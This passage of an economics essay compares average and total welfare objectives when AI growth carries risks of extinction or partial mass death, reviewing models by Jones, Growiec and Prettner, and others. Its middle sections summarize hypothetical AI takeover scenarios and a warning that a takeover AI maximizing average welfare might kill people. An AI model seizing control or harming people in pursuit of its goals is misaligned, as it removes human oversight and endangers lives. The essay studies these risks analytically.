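where nₜ is the size of generation t, N_T is the number of people in all generations up to T, and c̄ is a consumption threshold. Méjean and colleagues write β for the numbers weight ν. They average W over all possible dates of extinction, giving each its probability. At ν = 1 this is a total with a critical level, and at ν = 0 it is an average over every generation in the model.

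The table shows the weights at which the 2 °C path is best when γ, the curvature of utility, is 1.5. At lower weights, the 3 °C path is best.

| Extra yearly extinction risk per degree (b) | Numbers weights that favor 2 °C |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.9 and above |
| 1 in a million | 0.4 and above |
| 2 to 3 in a million | 0.2 and above |
| 4 to 9 in a million | 0.1 and above |
| 1 in 100,000 or more | All, including 0 |

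The average and the total lead to the same policy when warming adds enough extinction risk, and the level needed is surprisingly low. At 1 in 100,000, one extra degree for a century raises the chance of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. The weight also makes no difference when warming adds no extinction risk, because every policy then leads to the same expected population.

The two objectives differ most when γ is 3 or more and b is 1 in a million. The average objective then favors continuing past emission trends, the least ambitious policy, while the total objective favors the 2 °C path, the most ambitious. Raising ν from 0 to 0.1 is enough to switch the choice from the first to the second. Under the average objective, preventing extinction helps only because later generations are richer and raise the average. With a high γ, their extra wealth adds little utility, so the gain is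 small. When ν is above 0, the number of people who live also counts directly.

In the later study *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2023) look for the best amount of carbon to emit instead of comparing fixed paths. This amount falls as the weight on population rises, but the weight hardly matters when inequality aversion is extremely low or high.

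These results give some support to the suggestion in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) that rival views about population might all imply the same climate policy. If so, policymakers could act without settling which view is right. But the agreement in Méjean and colleagues depends on the type of catastrophe. In their model either everyone survives or humanity ends, and extinction is normally a loss under both the average and the total. When half the population dies and capital is intact, the deaths are a loss under the total but not under the snapshot average, so no level of risk would reconcile the two.

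Méjean and colleagues name partial extinction as a subject for future work. Extending their formula to it would require deciding how to count people who die young. If a modeler only lowered the population in every year after the catastrophe, the formula with ν at zero would have the same fault as the snapshot average. Counting each person once, by their lifetime welfare, would prevent this.

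## Why the choice looks like a mere change of discount rate

If population follows the same path whatever the planner decides, choosing between the average and the total objective amounts to choosing a discount rate. Many growth economists treat the choice this way, but the equivalence fails when the planner's decision can cause part of the population to die.

### The equivalence

Suppose population grows at a fixed rate n under every option, so that N(t) = N₀ · e^(nt). Total welfare is then

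W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N₀ · e^(nt) · u(c(t)) dt

= N₀ · ∫ e^(−(ρ−n)t) · u(c(t)) dt.

The starting population N₀ multiplies the welfare of every option by the same number, so it can't change their ranking. Without that factor, the total objective is the average objective with a discount rate of ρ − n instead of ρ. For a planner with a numbers weight of ν, the rate is ρ − νn.

If ρ is 3 percent and population grows by 1 percent a year, a planner who maximizes total welfare discounts average welfare at 2 percent. Average welfare a century from now then counts for 14 percent as much as average welfare today, instead of the 5 percent it would count for if the planner maximized average welfare.

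*Population Growth*, the HET Website's guide to this part of growth theory, explains that discounting at ρ alone penalizes future people twice, once for living later and once for belonging to a larger generation. David Cass nevertheless used ρ alone in a 1965 model with a growing population, while Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz defended ρ − n in 1970.

Because of this equivalence, an economist can solve a model once for a range of discount rates and let readers pick the rate that fits their objective.

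### When the decision kills people

The proof depends on the population term being the same under every option. Suppose that one option immediately kills a share x of the population, which then grows at the rate n as before. Total welfare under that option is

W = (1 − x) · N₀ · ∫ e^(−(ρ−n)t) · u(c(t)) dt.

The average objective has no factor of 1 − x, and changing the discount rate cannot replace it. If survivors consume as much as they would have without the catastrophe, the average objective gives the same score with or without the catastrophe at every discount rate, while total welfare is lower by the share x with the catastrophe.

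The equivalence also fails if the decision changes the population growth rate. With ρ at 3 percent and constant consumption, total welfare is a third lower if population stays constant than if it grows by 1 percent a year, while average welfare is the same in both cases.

### A yearly risk of mass death

Suppose that each year brings a probability h of a catastrophe that kills a share x of the population, and that the population never makes up the loss. Expected population then falls behind its old path by h·x a year. After t years it is lower by a factor of e^(−hxt), which works just like a discount factor. The total objective therefore has an effective discount rate of

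ρ − n + h·x,

while the rate under the average objective stays at ρ. If the catastrophe kills everyone instead, welfare stops under both objectives, and both rates rise by the full h.

The figures below are for a hazard of 1 percent a year, with ρ at 3 percent and a population that would otherwise be constant.

| Yearly hazard | Effective rate, average | Effective rate, total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% |
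| 1% chance that half the population dies | 3% | 3.5% |
| 1% chance that everyone dies | 4% | 4% |

Adding half a percentage point to the discount rate lowers the value of a constant stream of welfare by 14 percent. With the utility function 7 − 1/c, a planner who maximizes total welfare would give up 46 percent of everyone's consumption forever to remove the risk of losing half the population, while one who maximizes average welfare would give up nothing. Both would give up 60 percent to remove the extinction risk.

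These figures leave out the survivors' gain. If capital survives and the gain lasts, the hazard raises the discount rate by roughly h times the percentage of welfare that each catastrophe destroys. Losing half the population lowers total welfare by 48 percent with ordinary capital and 46 percent under full automation, so the discount rate under the total objective still rises by nearly half a percentage point. Under the average objective, the rate falls slightly, by 0.03 or 0.08 points, because the planner expects survivors to be richer.

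The term h·x is also each person's extra risk of dying in a year. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a selfish person discounts the future as much for a risk of dying alone as for an equal risk of dying along with everyone else. The total planner responds to a partial hazard as that person would, while the average planner ignores it.

Their model also covers planners between the two objectives. With a yearly extinction risk M, an individual death rate m and a birth rate b, welfare a year from now has the weight

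(1 − M) · (1 − m)^ν · (1 + b)^ν.

Extinction risk counts in full whatever ν is, while individual mortality counts in full at ν = 1 and not at all at ν = 0. If births exactly replace deaths, only 1 − M is left. Growiec and Prettner say that reproduction hedges against individual mortality, meaning ordinary deaths spread over time. A catastrophe that kills half the population raises m without raising b, so reproduction offsets it only if births increase afterwards.

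The paradox in their title is that people who expect extinction become more impatient and invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. Under the total objective, a partial hazard also increases impatience, but by h·x instead of h. This argument assumes that nobody can change the hazard. They accept that it fails if people believe a particular measure would lower the risk. A planner deciding whether to adopt a dangerous technology is choosing the hazard, so it doesn't belong in a fixed discount rate.

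### Growiec and Prettner's takeover scenarios

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, relies on the equivalence in analyzing how much extinction risk a planner should accept in exchange for the growth that AI could bring.

The possible futures depend on four probabilities. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the world's most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃. If they don't, the AI may still be unable to correct its goals when circumstances change, which has probability p₄. The probability of doom is

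p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, this comes to 19 percent.

Growiec and Prettner argue that growth can explode only after an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. They assume growth of 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and 5 to 40 percent with one. After a takeover, output is proportional to capital, as it is under full automation. If the AI has the right goals and can correct them, people enjoy the growth without any added risk, an outcome they call cornucopia.

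They describe several ways a takeover could go wrong. The AI might not care about people at all, or might pursue a distorted version of what people want. Rapid growth might have side effects, such as pollution or new weapons, that build up until they become deadly. The AI might also stop working after people have come to depend on it.

Only this last case clearly leaves survivors. They might have to fall back on primitive technology amid violent conflict, and whether humanity recovered would depend on the state of the world at the time. The survivors' gain would be small, because people couldn't run the machines without the AI. None of the scenarios includes a catastrophe that kills part of humanity and leaves the rest with a working economy.

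### The welfare formulas

Welfare without a takeover is

W₀ = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C₀ · e^(gt)) dt,

where C₀ is consumption today and g is 1.75 percent. If a takeover kills everyone at once with probability p₃ and otherwise leads to cornucopia, expected welfare is

W = (1 − p₃) · ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C₀ · e^(Gt)) dt,

where G is the faster growth rate. For an extinction that is certain to happen in year T, the integral stops at T. For a risk that builds up over time, utility in each year is multiplied by the probability that humanity still exists.

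The utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

which becomes log C when γ is 1. Growiec and Prettner call γ risk aversion and write it as θ. Utility is zero at C = 1, which they interpret as subsistence. For γ above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1).

These formulas leave out population N, so readers who prefer total welfare can replace ρ with ρ − n, and those who prefer a compromise can use ρ − νn. According to Growiec and Prettner, this works only if the decision to adopt AI does not affect population growth.

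Their calculation still works if everyone dies, since utility is zero afterwards whatever the population would have been, but it can fail if only some people die. The condition has to cover the size of the population as well as its growth rate, because half of humanity could die at the takeover and the survivors could then increase at the old rate n. Growiec and Prettner mention that AI might design deadly pathogens or make nuclear escalation easier, and either could well kill only part of the population.

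### Total consumption or consumption per person?

The paper is unclear about whether C is total consumption or consumption per person. It describes C as human consumption and subtracts it from total output to find investment, which makes sense only if C is a total. But it discusses the results in terms of consumption per person, and setting C₀ to 47,000 exactly reproduces the published figures for what the planner would pay to avoid extinction. That value is close to US consumption per person, which the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2024), in *Real personal consumption expenditures per capita*, put at $46,576 for early 2024. Using world consumption, which is in the tens of trillions of dollars, would lower the main risk estimate from 0.28 percent to about one in ten million.

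Whether C is total consumption or consumption per person, the deaths of part of the population don't in themselves lower welfare. Suppose half the population dies after a takeover and all the machines survive. Total output and total consumption don't change, so welfare stays the same if C is total consumption. If C is consumption per person, it doubles and welfare rises. The deaths lower welfare only if the welfare function multiplies utility by the population, N.

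### How much risk the planner accepts

The risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which adopting AI is still the better choice in a model. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, with a discount rate of 3 percent, growth of 30 percent after a takeover and risk aversion of 1.5, the cutoff for immediate extinction is 0.0028, or 0.28 percent. One sentence in the paper gives it as 0.0028 percent, but the table and the formula both give 0.28 percent.

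The cutoff is low because, in this model, people's utility today is already close to its maximum. At a consumption of 47,000, utility is 1.991 and the maximum is 2, so even infinite wealth would raise utility by less than half a percent. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain without the risk.

The table gives cutoffs for three levels of risk aversion. The extinction figures are from Growiec and Prettner. The others are calculated from their formulas, assuming that population is otherwise constant and that survivors share all the output of a fully automated economy.

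| Risk aversion γ | Extinction, both objectives | Half the population dies, total | Half the population dies, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 94% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.56% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 100% |

Risk aversion matters far more than the speed of growth. With risk aversion (γ) of 1.5, increasing growth from 5 to 40 percent a year raises the extinction cutoff only from 0.11 to 0.30 percent. With logarithmic utility, which has no upper bound, the same change raises it from 9 to 53 percent.

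The extremely low cutoffs also depend on how the model values life. If consumption of 47,000 is measured in dollars, subsistence at C = 1 is one dollar a year. The value of a life-year, v, is then about 430 years of consumption at a γ of 1.5 and 47,000 years at a γ of 2, while estimates from the US labor market put it at around 6. If subsistence is raised until v equals 6, the extinction cutoffs become 59 percent for a γ of 1, 16 percent for 1.5 and 8 percent for 2. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on an implausibly low subsistence level.

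In their main case, the planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because at a discount rate of 3 percent everything after that date is worth about 0.28 percent of the whole future. Given a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would accept an AI that might turn deadly after 50 years if the probability of that is below 1.2 percent. If the risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never adopts AI.

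The equivalence works well for these extinction results. If population grows by 1 percent a year, the total objective requires a discount rate of 2 percent instead of 3. The cutoff for immediate extinction falls only from 0.28 to 0.27 percent, and the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 to 296 years. With logarithmic utility, the cutoff rises from 45 to 55 percent. These are noticeable but ordinary effects of a lower discount rate.

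### When half the population dies

When the objective is total welfare, the cutoffs for losing half the population are only about twice those for extinction. When it is average welfare, risk aversion does not affect the decision, because every survivor is richer than they would have been without AI.

The planner's tolerance for risk therefore stays low under the total objective when a catastrophe kills only part of the population, but not under the average. The same is true of risks that build up over time. In one version of the model, the yearly extinction risk rises toward a limit as consumption grows, and the planner in the main case accepts a limit of at most 0.0088 percent. If each catastrophe killed half the population instead, the h·x formula would double this maximum to 0.0176 percent under the total objective, ignoring any survivors' gain, and there would be no maximum under the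 average.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much consumption the planner would give up each year to make AI safe. They use logarithmic utility here because with a higher γ the planner would either reject AI or give up almost all consumption. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

If there were the same 10 percent chance of half the population dying, a planner using total welfare would still give up 63 percent of consumption to eliminate the risk. A planner using average welfare would give up nothing, and would need 7 percent more consumption to accept eliminating it.

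Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. In their model, the risk of extinction alone justifies much more spending under either objective. They add that the true danger is greater than their estimates, which leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. Many such events would probably kill only part of the population. These partial losses strengthen the case for spending under the total objective, but under the average objective they do so only if they also make survivors poorer.

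The total objective doesn't always rule out mass death either. With logarithmic utility, a v of 6 and 30 percent growth, a planner using the total would accept the certain death of half of humanity, because the survivors' growing wealth eventually outweighs the lives lost. This result requires utility to rise without limit. With a γ of 1.5 and the same v, the cutoff is 32 percent.

### An AI that maximizes the average

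The planner in these calculations only decides whether to adopt AI. An AI that had taken over could also change the size of the population, so Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI with the Millian goal might kill people. They expect an AI that maximizes total welfare to aim for a huge population with lives barely worth living.

The AI has a motive to kill people when utility depends on consumption per person, because under full automation every death leaves more for everyone else. In the main case, halving the population would initially raise each survivor's utility by only 0.14 percent, but an AI that cared only about that utility would still prefer it. If utility depended on total consumption, as it does in the paper's formulas as written, the AI would have no reason to prefer a smaller or larger population.

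The warning is about an AI whose goals are aligned with human welfare in principle. If such an AI killed half of humanity and shared the output among the survivors, the species would still exist and consumption would still grow by 30 percent a year. This outcome would count as cornucopia under the paper's welfare formula and score slightly higher than if everyone had lived.

If the AI maximized average lifetime welfare, it would lose most of its reason to kill, though it would still have reason to prevent the births of people whose lives would be good but below average.

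## One tenth dead for certain, or a one-in-ten chance of extinction

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, circulated in 2023 and published in 2024) studies the same trade-off between growth and extinction risk under the total objective. Jones says at the end that his planner would treat the certain death of a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance of extinction alike. This makes the model easy to extend to partial losses, but it also raises the question of whether the two are equally bad.

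### How much extinction risk the planner accepts

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by about 10 percent but brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Another year is worth the risk as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g,

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a life-year at consumption c. The left side is the expected loss of life, measured in years of consumption, and the right side is the gain in consumption. As people get richer, v rises, until more growth no longer justifies the risk.

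Today v is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the planner stops when v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and brings a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years, makes people 57 percent richer and brings a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner never starts, because v is already above the stopping point of 5.

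The second model has a single decision. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but there is a one-time probability δ that everyone dies at once. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U_AI is total welfare with AI when nothing goes wrong, the planner adopts AI as long as

(1 − δ) · U_AI > U₀,

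which gives a risk cutoff of

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U_AI.

With the utility function 7 − 1/c and a discount rate of 2 percent after allowing for births and deaths, welfare per person is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it. The cutoff is therefore 4.9 percent. Jones also considers an AI that halves mortality, which raises the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, and one that immediately makes consumption infinite.

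| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk because the utility from consumption has a ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk because they increase the number of people alive, and the total objective puts no ceiling on the value of a larger population.

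The snapshot average objective does not count those longer lives, for the same reason that it does not count lives lost. If births and deaths balance before AI arrives, its extinction cutoff with γ at 2 is also 4.9 percent, and it stays there when mortality halves.

Jones points out that people with low consumption have more to gain from growth and would accept larger gambles. His v of 6 is for an average American. Using the 101-country average v of 2.7 would raise the cutoff for 10 percent growth and a γ of 2 from 4.9 to 9.4 percent.

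### Why the two risks score the same

Suppose that eight billion people are alive. In one case, 800 million of them, chosen at random, are certain to die. In the other, there is a 10 percent chance that all eight billion die. Each person has a 10 percent chance of dying in both cases. Jones's planner adds up everyone's expected utility, so if those who live are equally well off, the score is

N · (1 − 0.1) · u(c) = 0.9 · N · u(c)

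either way. Only each person's own risk enters the sum, so it makes no difference whether people die separately or together.

The same is true of a risk that recurs every year. Suppose running the AI killed 1 percent of people each year, instead of carrying a 1 percent annual chance of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, Jones's planner would still run it for 40 years, knowing that a third of humanity would die.

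With any numbers weight ν below 1, the chance of extinction lowers welfare more than the certain deaths do. The certain deaths multiply welfare by 0.9^ν, while the chance of extinction multiplies it by 0.9 whatever ν is. At ν = 0.5, the certain deaths lower welfare by 5 percent and the chance of extinction lowers it by 10 percent. Under the average objective, the certain deaths don't lower welfare. Extinction therefore ranks as the worse risk, as some people think it should, but only because the average objective gives no weight to 800 million deaths.

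### When only part of the population dies

Suppose that AI kills a share x of the population with probability δ, that the population never makes up the loss, and that the survivors still enjoy 10 percent growth. Expected total welfare with AI is then

(1 − δ) · U_AI + δ · (1 − x) · U_AI = (1 − δx) · U_AI.

The planner adopts AI if this exceeds U₀, so the cutoff becomes δ*/x. The last column below gives Jones's results. The other columns are unpublished calculations from this extension of his model.

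| Case | A tenth die | Half die | Nine tenths die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ near 1 | 100% | 70% | 39% | 35% |
| γ = 2 | 49% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| γ = 3 | 19% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| γ = 2, mortality halved | 100% | 58% | 32% | 29% |

The cutoffs for a partial loss depend somewhat on whether survivors keep the AI. If the catastrophe also returned the survivors to 2 percent growth, the cutoffs for γ = 2 would be 34 percent when a tenth die, 9.3 percent when half die and 5.4 percent when nine tenths die.

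A cutoff of 100 percent means the planner adopts AI even if the deaths are certain. This happens whenever the share killed is smaller than the extinction cutoff. When γ is 2, the planner would accept the certain death of up to 4.9 percent of humanity, or about 390 million people, in exchange for 10 percent growth. If AI also halved mortality among the survivors, the planner would accept 2.3 billion deaths.

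A planner who maximizes total welfare may accept even greater losses. Jones shows that if AI brings infinite consumption and halves mortality, a planner with γ = 2 who hardly discounts the future accepts an extinction risk of up to 91 percent. The same planner would accept the certain death of 91 percent of humanity. In this version of the model, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, so the additional people eventually outnumber the dead. In Jones's simpler example, the number of births is fixed, so doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount the future accepts an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

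Under the average objective, there is no cutoff for a partial loss. Consumption per person in Jones's model grows at a given rate however many people are alive, because the model has no capital for survivors to share. The deaths therefore don't change the average, which AI raises from 325 to 341.7. If capital is added to the model, the deaths raise the average. The figures below are for full automation, γ = 2 and a catastrophe that is certain to happen, and show total welfare per member of the original population.

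| Share killed | Average, no capital | Average, full automation | Total, full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nobody killed | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| 0% | 341.7 | 341.7 | 341.7 |
| 10% | 341.7 | 342.5 | 308.3 |
| 50% | 341.7 | 345.8 | 172.9 |
| 99% | 341.7 | 349.9 | 3.5 |

A planner who maximizes average welfare would adopt AI even if it were certain to kill 99 percent of people. With capital in the model, that planner would prefer an AI that kills them to one that doesn't. The survivors' gain barely matters to a planner who maximizes total welfare, since it raises the cutoff for losing half the population only from 9.8 to 9.9 percent.

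### Whether extinction deserves extra weight

Jones acknowledges that many people don't regard the two risks as equivalent, and says their view could lead to more cautious cutoffs. One reason for it is that extinction would rule out all future generations. The total objective already counts those generations, and they make the extinction risk worse than the certain loss only if the population would recover from losing a tenth of its people. In the extension above it doesn't recover, so a tenth of all later people never live, which equals the expected loss of later people from a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

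Another reason is that extinction would destroy things that no single death destroys. Growiec and Prettner mention the loss of human history and heritage, though they also ask whether the past has any value beyond what it offers people now alive. One could also rank the risks the other way, because the certain loss guarantees 800 million deaths, whereas the gamble gives a 90 percent chance that nobody dies.

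One response is to make the planner cautious about population size, as people are about their incomes. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) replaces population N with its logarithm and then with a more sharply curved function. When the population grows by 1 percent a year without AI and 2 percent with it, the planner accepts an extinction risk of 52 percent under the ordinary total, 36 percent with the logarithm and 8 percent with the sharper curve.

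These figures depend on the units used for population, because the value of extinction stays at zero while the logarithm of N changes with the units. With a γ of 2, a discount rate of 3 percent and immediate infinite consumption, the logarithmic version gives a cutoff of 53 percent if the present population counts as one unit, and 10 percent if each person does.

Valuing population with a concave function also has an unwelcome effect on partial losses. If the population N is constant, any function of N multiplies welfare both with and without AI and cancels, so the extinction cutoff in Jones's 10 percent growth case remains 4.9 percent. But a concave function reduces the welfare loss when only some people die. The natural logarithm of eight billion is 22.8, and it falls only to 22.1 if half the population dies. A planner who multiplied welfare by this logarithm would accept the certain death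 of 67 percent of humanity in exchange for 10 percent growth.

Adding a separate loss for extinction avoids this problem. If extinction were twice as bad as the loss of everyone's welfare, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 4.9 to 2.4 percent, while the cutoffs for partial losses would stay the same. But economists have no obvious way to measure the extra loss or the numbers weight.

### The evolutionary argument

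Growiec and Prettner say that the stronger aversion to shared risks comes from evolution, citing a 2010 handbook chapter by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) explains the argument, which Robson first made in the 1990s.

Suppose individuals live for one generation and have either one or three offspring, with equal probability. If each individual's luck is separate, a large population has two offspring per individual on average and doubles every generation. If everyone shares the same luck, the population stays level in some generations and triples in others. Over two typical generations it grows threefold instead of fourfold. In general, the long-run growth rate is the logarithm of average offspring when risks are separate, and the average of the logarithm of offspring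 when they are shared. Growth is slower under shared risks whenever offspring numbers vary, so natural selection favors individuals who avoid them.

The difference is greatest when the shared risk is extinction. Suppose each individual has a 10 percent chance of dying before reproducing and otherwise has two offspring. If the deaths are independent, the population grows by 80 percent each generation. If the risk is shared, so that one disaster would kill everyone, the population doubles each generation until the first disaster, and its chance of lasting 50 generations is only 0.5 percent. The expected population after 50 generations is still the same in both cases, because the population facing the shared risk is enormous if it survives. Jones's planner, who looks at expected numbers, is therefore indifferent between the two risks, but natural selection works on the lineages that actually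 survive.

The economists Robatto and Szentes replied that the result depends on how one describes the risk. A population that stays level in one generation and triples in the next ends up the same size as one that grows by 73 percent in each. The shared risk therefore lowers growth compared with steady doubling, but not compared with steady growth of 73 percent. In their continuous-time model, where birth and death rates don't depend on age, individuals should therefore have the same attitude to shared and separate risks.

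This reply doesn't apply to sudden mass death. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017) distinguishes changes in birth and death rates from natural disasters, which reduce the population instantly. Of the two, only disasters give individuals a reason to be more averse to shared risks.

Robson and Samuelson find that shared variation in fertility can raise long-run population growth when it occurs at young ages, but lowers it at older ages. Rare shared changes in death rates, among the young or the old, raise growth compared with a constant death rate at the same average. These findings therefore give no general evolutionary reason to fear every shared risk.

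Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat the two kinds of risk differently. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) reviews experiments by Oprea and Robalino in which the difference appeared even though only the people in the laboratory shared the outcome. But sharing an outcome in a laboratory is very different from the extinction of a species.

The evolutionary argument may explain why extinction seems worse than an equal number of separate deaths, but it doesn't establish that a planner should treat it as worse. Natural selection favors whatever leaves the most descendants, whereas the planner maximizes total or average welfare.

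### Individual death and the death of the species

Growiec and Prettner's finding in *The Paradox of Doom*, that births can offset separate deaths but not extinction, seems to contradict Jones.

They also consider the risks from a gene's point of view. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so births only partly replace a lost genome. Suppose the yearly risks of individual death and of extinction are both 1 percent and the population is constant. A selfish person then discounts the future by about 2 percent a year and a planner by 1 percent. If births make up half of the genetic loss from deaths, the gene's discount rate is about 1.5 percent.

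Growiec and Prettner disagree with Jones about births. Their planner ignores individual deaths only when births rise to replace the dead, whereas Jones holds the birth rate fixed. Both papers therefore imply that the certain death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of extinction if nobody replaces the dead, and less bad if new births replace them.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner suggest representing any extra aversion to extinction by a higher discount rate. This works poorly because a planner who especially feared extinction would want to put it off, but a higher discount rate makes a distant extinction matter less. In the paper's main case, raising the rate from 3 to 5 percent leaves the cutoff for immediate extinction at about 0.28 percent and makes the planner accept certain extinction after 118 years instead of 196.

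### What other AI growth models count

Recent models, including the 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, still concentrate on extinction. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares paths for economic growth, from a small productivity gain to an intelligence explosion with growth of 30 percent a year or more. Its catastrophe scenario follows Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. There seems to be no AI growth model from 2026 in which only part of humanity dies.

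Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending uses neither the total objective nor the snapshot average. Jones asks what one representative person would choose for selfish reasons. This person maximizes

u(c) + (1 − δ) · β · V,

where c is consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β is a discount factor. Spending on safety lowers c but also reduces the extinction risk δ. Because the person might die, the objective counts death as a loss, as Harsanyi's impartial observer would.

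The baseline extinction risk is 1 percent over ten years. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP each year. He also runs ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is small or hard to reduce.

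None of this depends on future generations. If Jones adds a future group as large as the present population and gives each member twice the lifetime welfare an average American has left, the baseline recommendation rises to 29.5 percent.

Jones motivates the calculation with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mainly because people limited their economic activity. He then models extinction risk the same way as pandemic mortality. This repeats the equivalence from *The A.I. Dilemma*, since a pandemic kills some people for certain and leaves most alive.

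The model extends easily to a partial loss. If there is a 1 percent chance that half the population dies, each person's risk of dying is 0.5 percent. Jones reports that at that level of risk, it is best to spend 8.3 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk. A planner who maximized average welfare among the people alive at each moment would spend nothing, as long as the catastrophe left the survivors no poorer.

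## Whether the population recovers, and why that decides the total score

Parfit ends *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He writes that most people believe the difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors is greater, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

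Parfit's reason is that civilization's future could be far longer than its past. The Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years, whereas civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Classical utilitarians such as Sidgwick would agree with him because extinction removes most of the happiness there could ever be. People who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and moral progress would also agree, since the highest achievements would come in later centuries.

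Under total welfare, the claim depends on how many children the survivors and their descendants have. A war that killed 99 percent of eight billion people would leave 80 million. If the population stayed at 80 million, the war would have removed 99 percent of all future life, and killing the survivors would remove the remaining 1 percent.

If the population instead grows by 1 percent a year, it returns to eight billion after about 460 years, and the world misses the equivalent of about 360 years of life at full population. Extinction also removes every later year, so the deaths of the last 1 percent matter more than those of the first 99 percent if humanity would otherwise have lasted longer than about 720 years. These figures are illustrative and assume constant consumption per person.

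Discounting gives less weight to the centuries after the recovery. At a rate of 1 percent a year, the war that kills 99 percent removes 94 percent of future welfare, and the deaths of the survivors remove the other 6 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, the shares are 30 and 70 percent. The two losses are equal at a rate just under 0.2 percent. The AI growth models above use 2 or 3 percent, and at those rates Parfit's ranking would be wrong even if humanity recovered fully within 500 years.

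### How much of a loss persists

In a 2023 working paper that became a chapter of the book *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, Alexandrie and Eden accept, for the sake of argument, the total objective without discounting, so that every generation counts equally. They question the demographic assumptions, and ask whether preventing extinction does more good per dollar than preventing smaller catastrophes.

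In their framework, governments care only about people now alive. They divide a fixed budget between risks, and each extra dollar spent on a risk reduces it by less than the dollar before. Governments therefore spend until the last dollar on every risk saves the same expected number of present lives. A philanthropist who has a little more money and also cares about future people then needs only one number for each risk:

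long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost.

For extinction, the share of people killed and the share of all present and future lives lost are both 100 percent, so the ratio of the second to the first is 1. If a catastrophe killed half of humanity but the population recovered quickly enough that only 5 percent of all present and future lives were lost, the ratio would be 0.1, and a dollar spent on preventing it would do a tenth as much good as a dollar spent on preventing extinction. If the population stayed at half its size, the ratio would be 1, and a dollar would do equal good in either case. Extinction would still be twice as bad, but governments would already have taken more of the cheaper measures to prevent it.

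The framework unrealistically assumes that governments spend sensibly on every risk and that spending on one risk has no effect on another. Disease surveillance, for instance, makes both mild and extremely deadly pandemics less likely. The ratio is more reliable as a measure of how much of a loss persists than as a guide to how to allocate money.

### Three accounts of fertility

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that natural resources limit the size of the population. When many people die, the survivors have more land each, so they can support more children, and the population grows until land is as scarce as before. Malthus expected most people to live at subsistence, but Alexandrie and Eden call any model where resources limit the population Malthusian, even if people in it live well. In these models the long-term value ratio is below 1, and it approaches zero if humanity lasts long after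 the recovery.

Other researchers think social norms about family size matter more than income. If couples want the same number of children before and after a catastrophe, then until the norms change, a population that falls by half will stay half as large as it would otherwise have been. The ratio is then 1 for a catastrophe of any size.

In the third account, parents weigh children against their own consumption. The economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker developed this model in the late 1980s and used it in *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth* (1989) to study, among other things, sudden changes in population and capital. Alexandrie and Eden use a version in which each person's utility is

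uₜ = cₜ^σ + a · nₜ^(1−ε) · uₜ₊₁,

where c is the parent's consumption, n is the number of children and uₜ₊₁ is the utility of each child. The parameter a measures how much parents care about their children. The exponents, σ = 0.3 and 1 − ε = 0.71, mean that extra consumption and extra children both add less and less.

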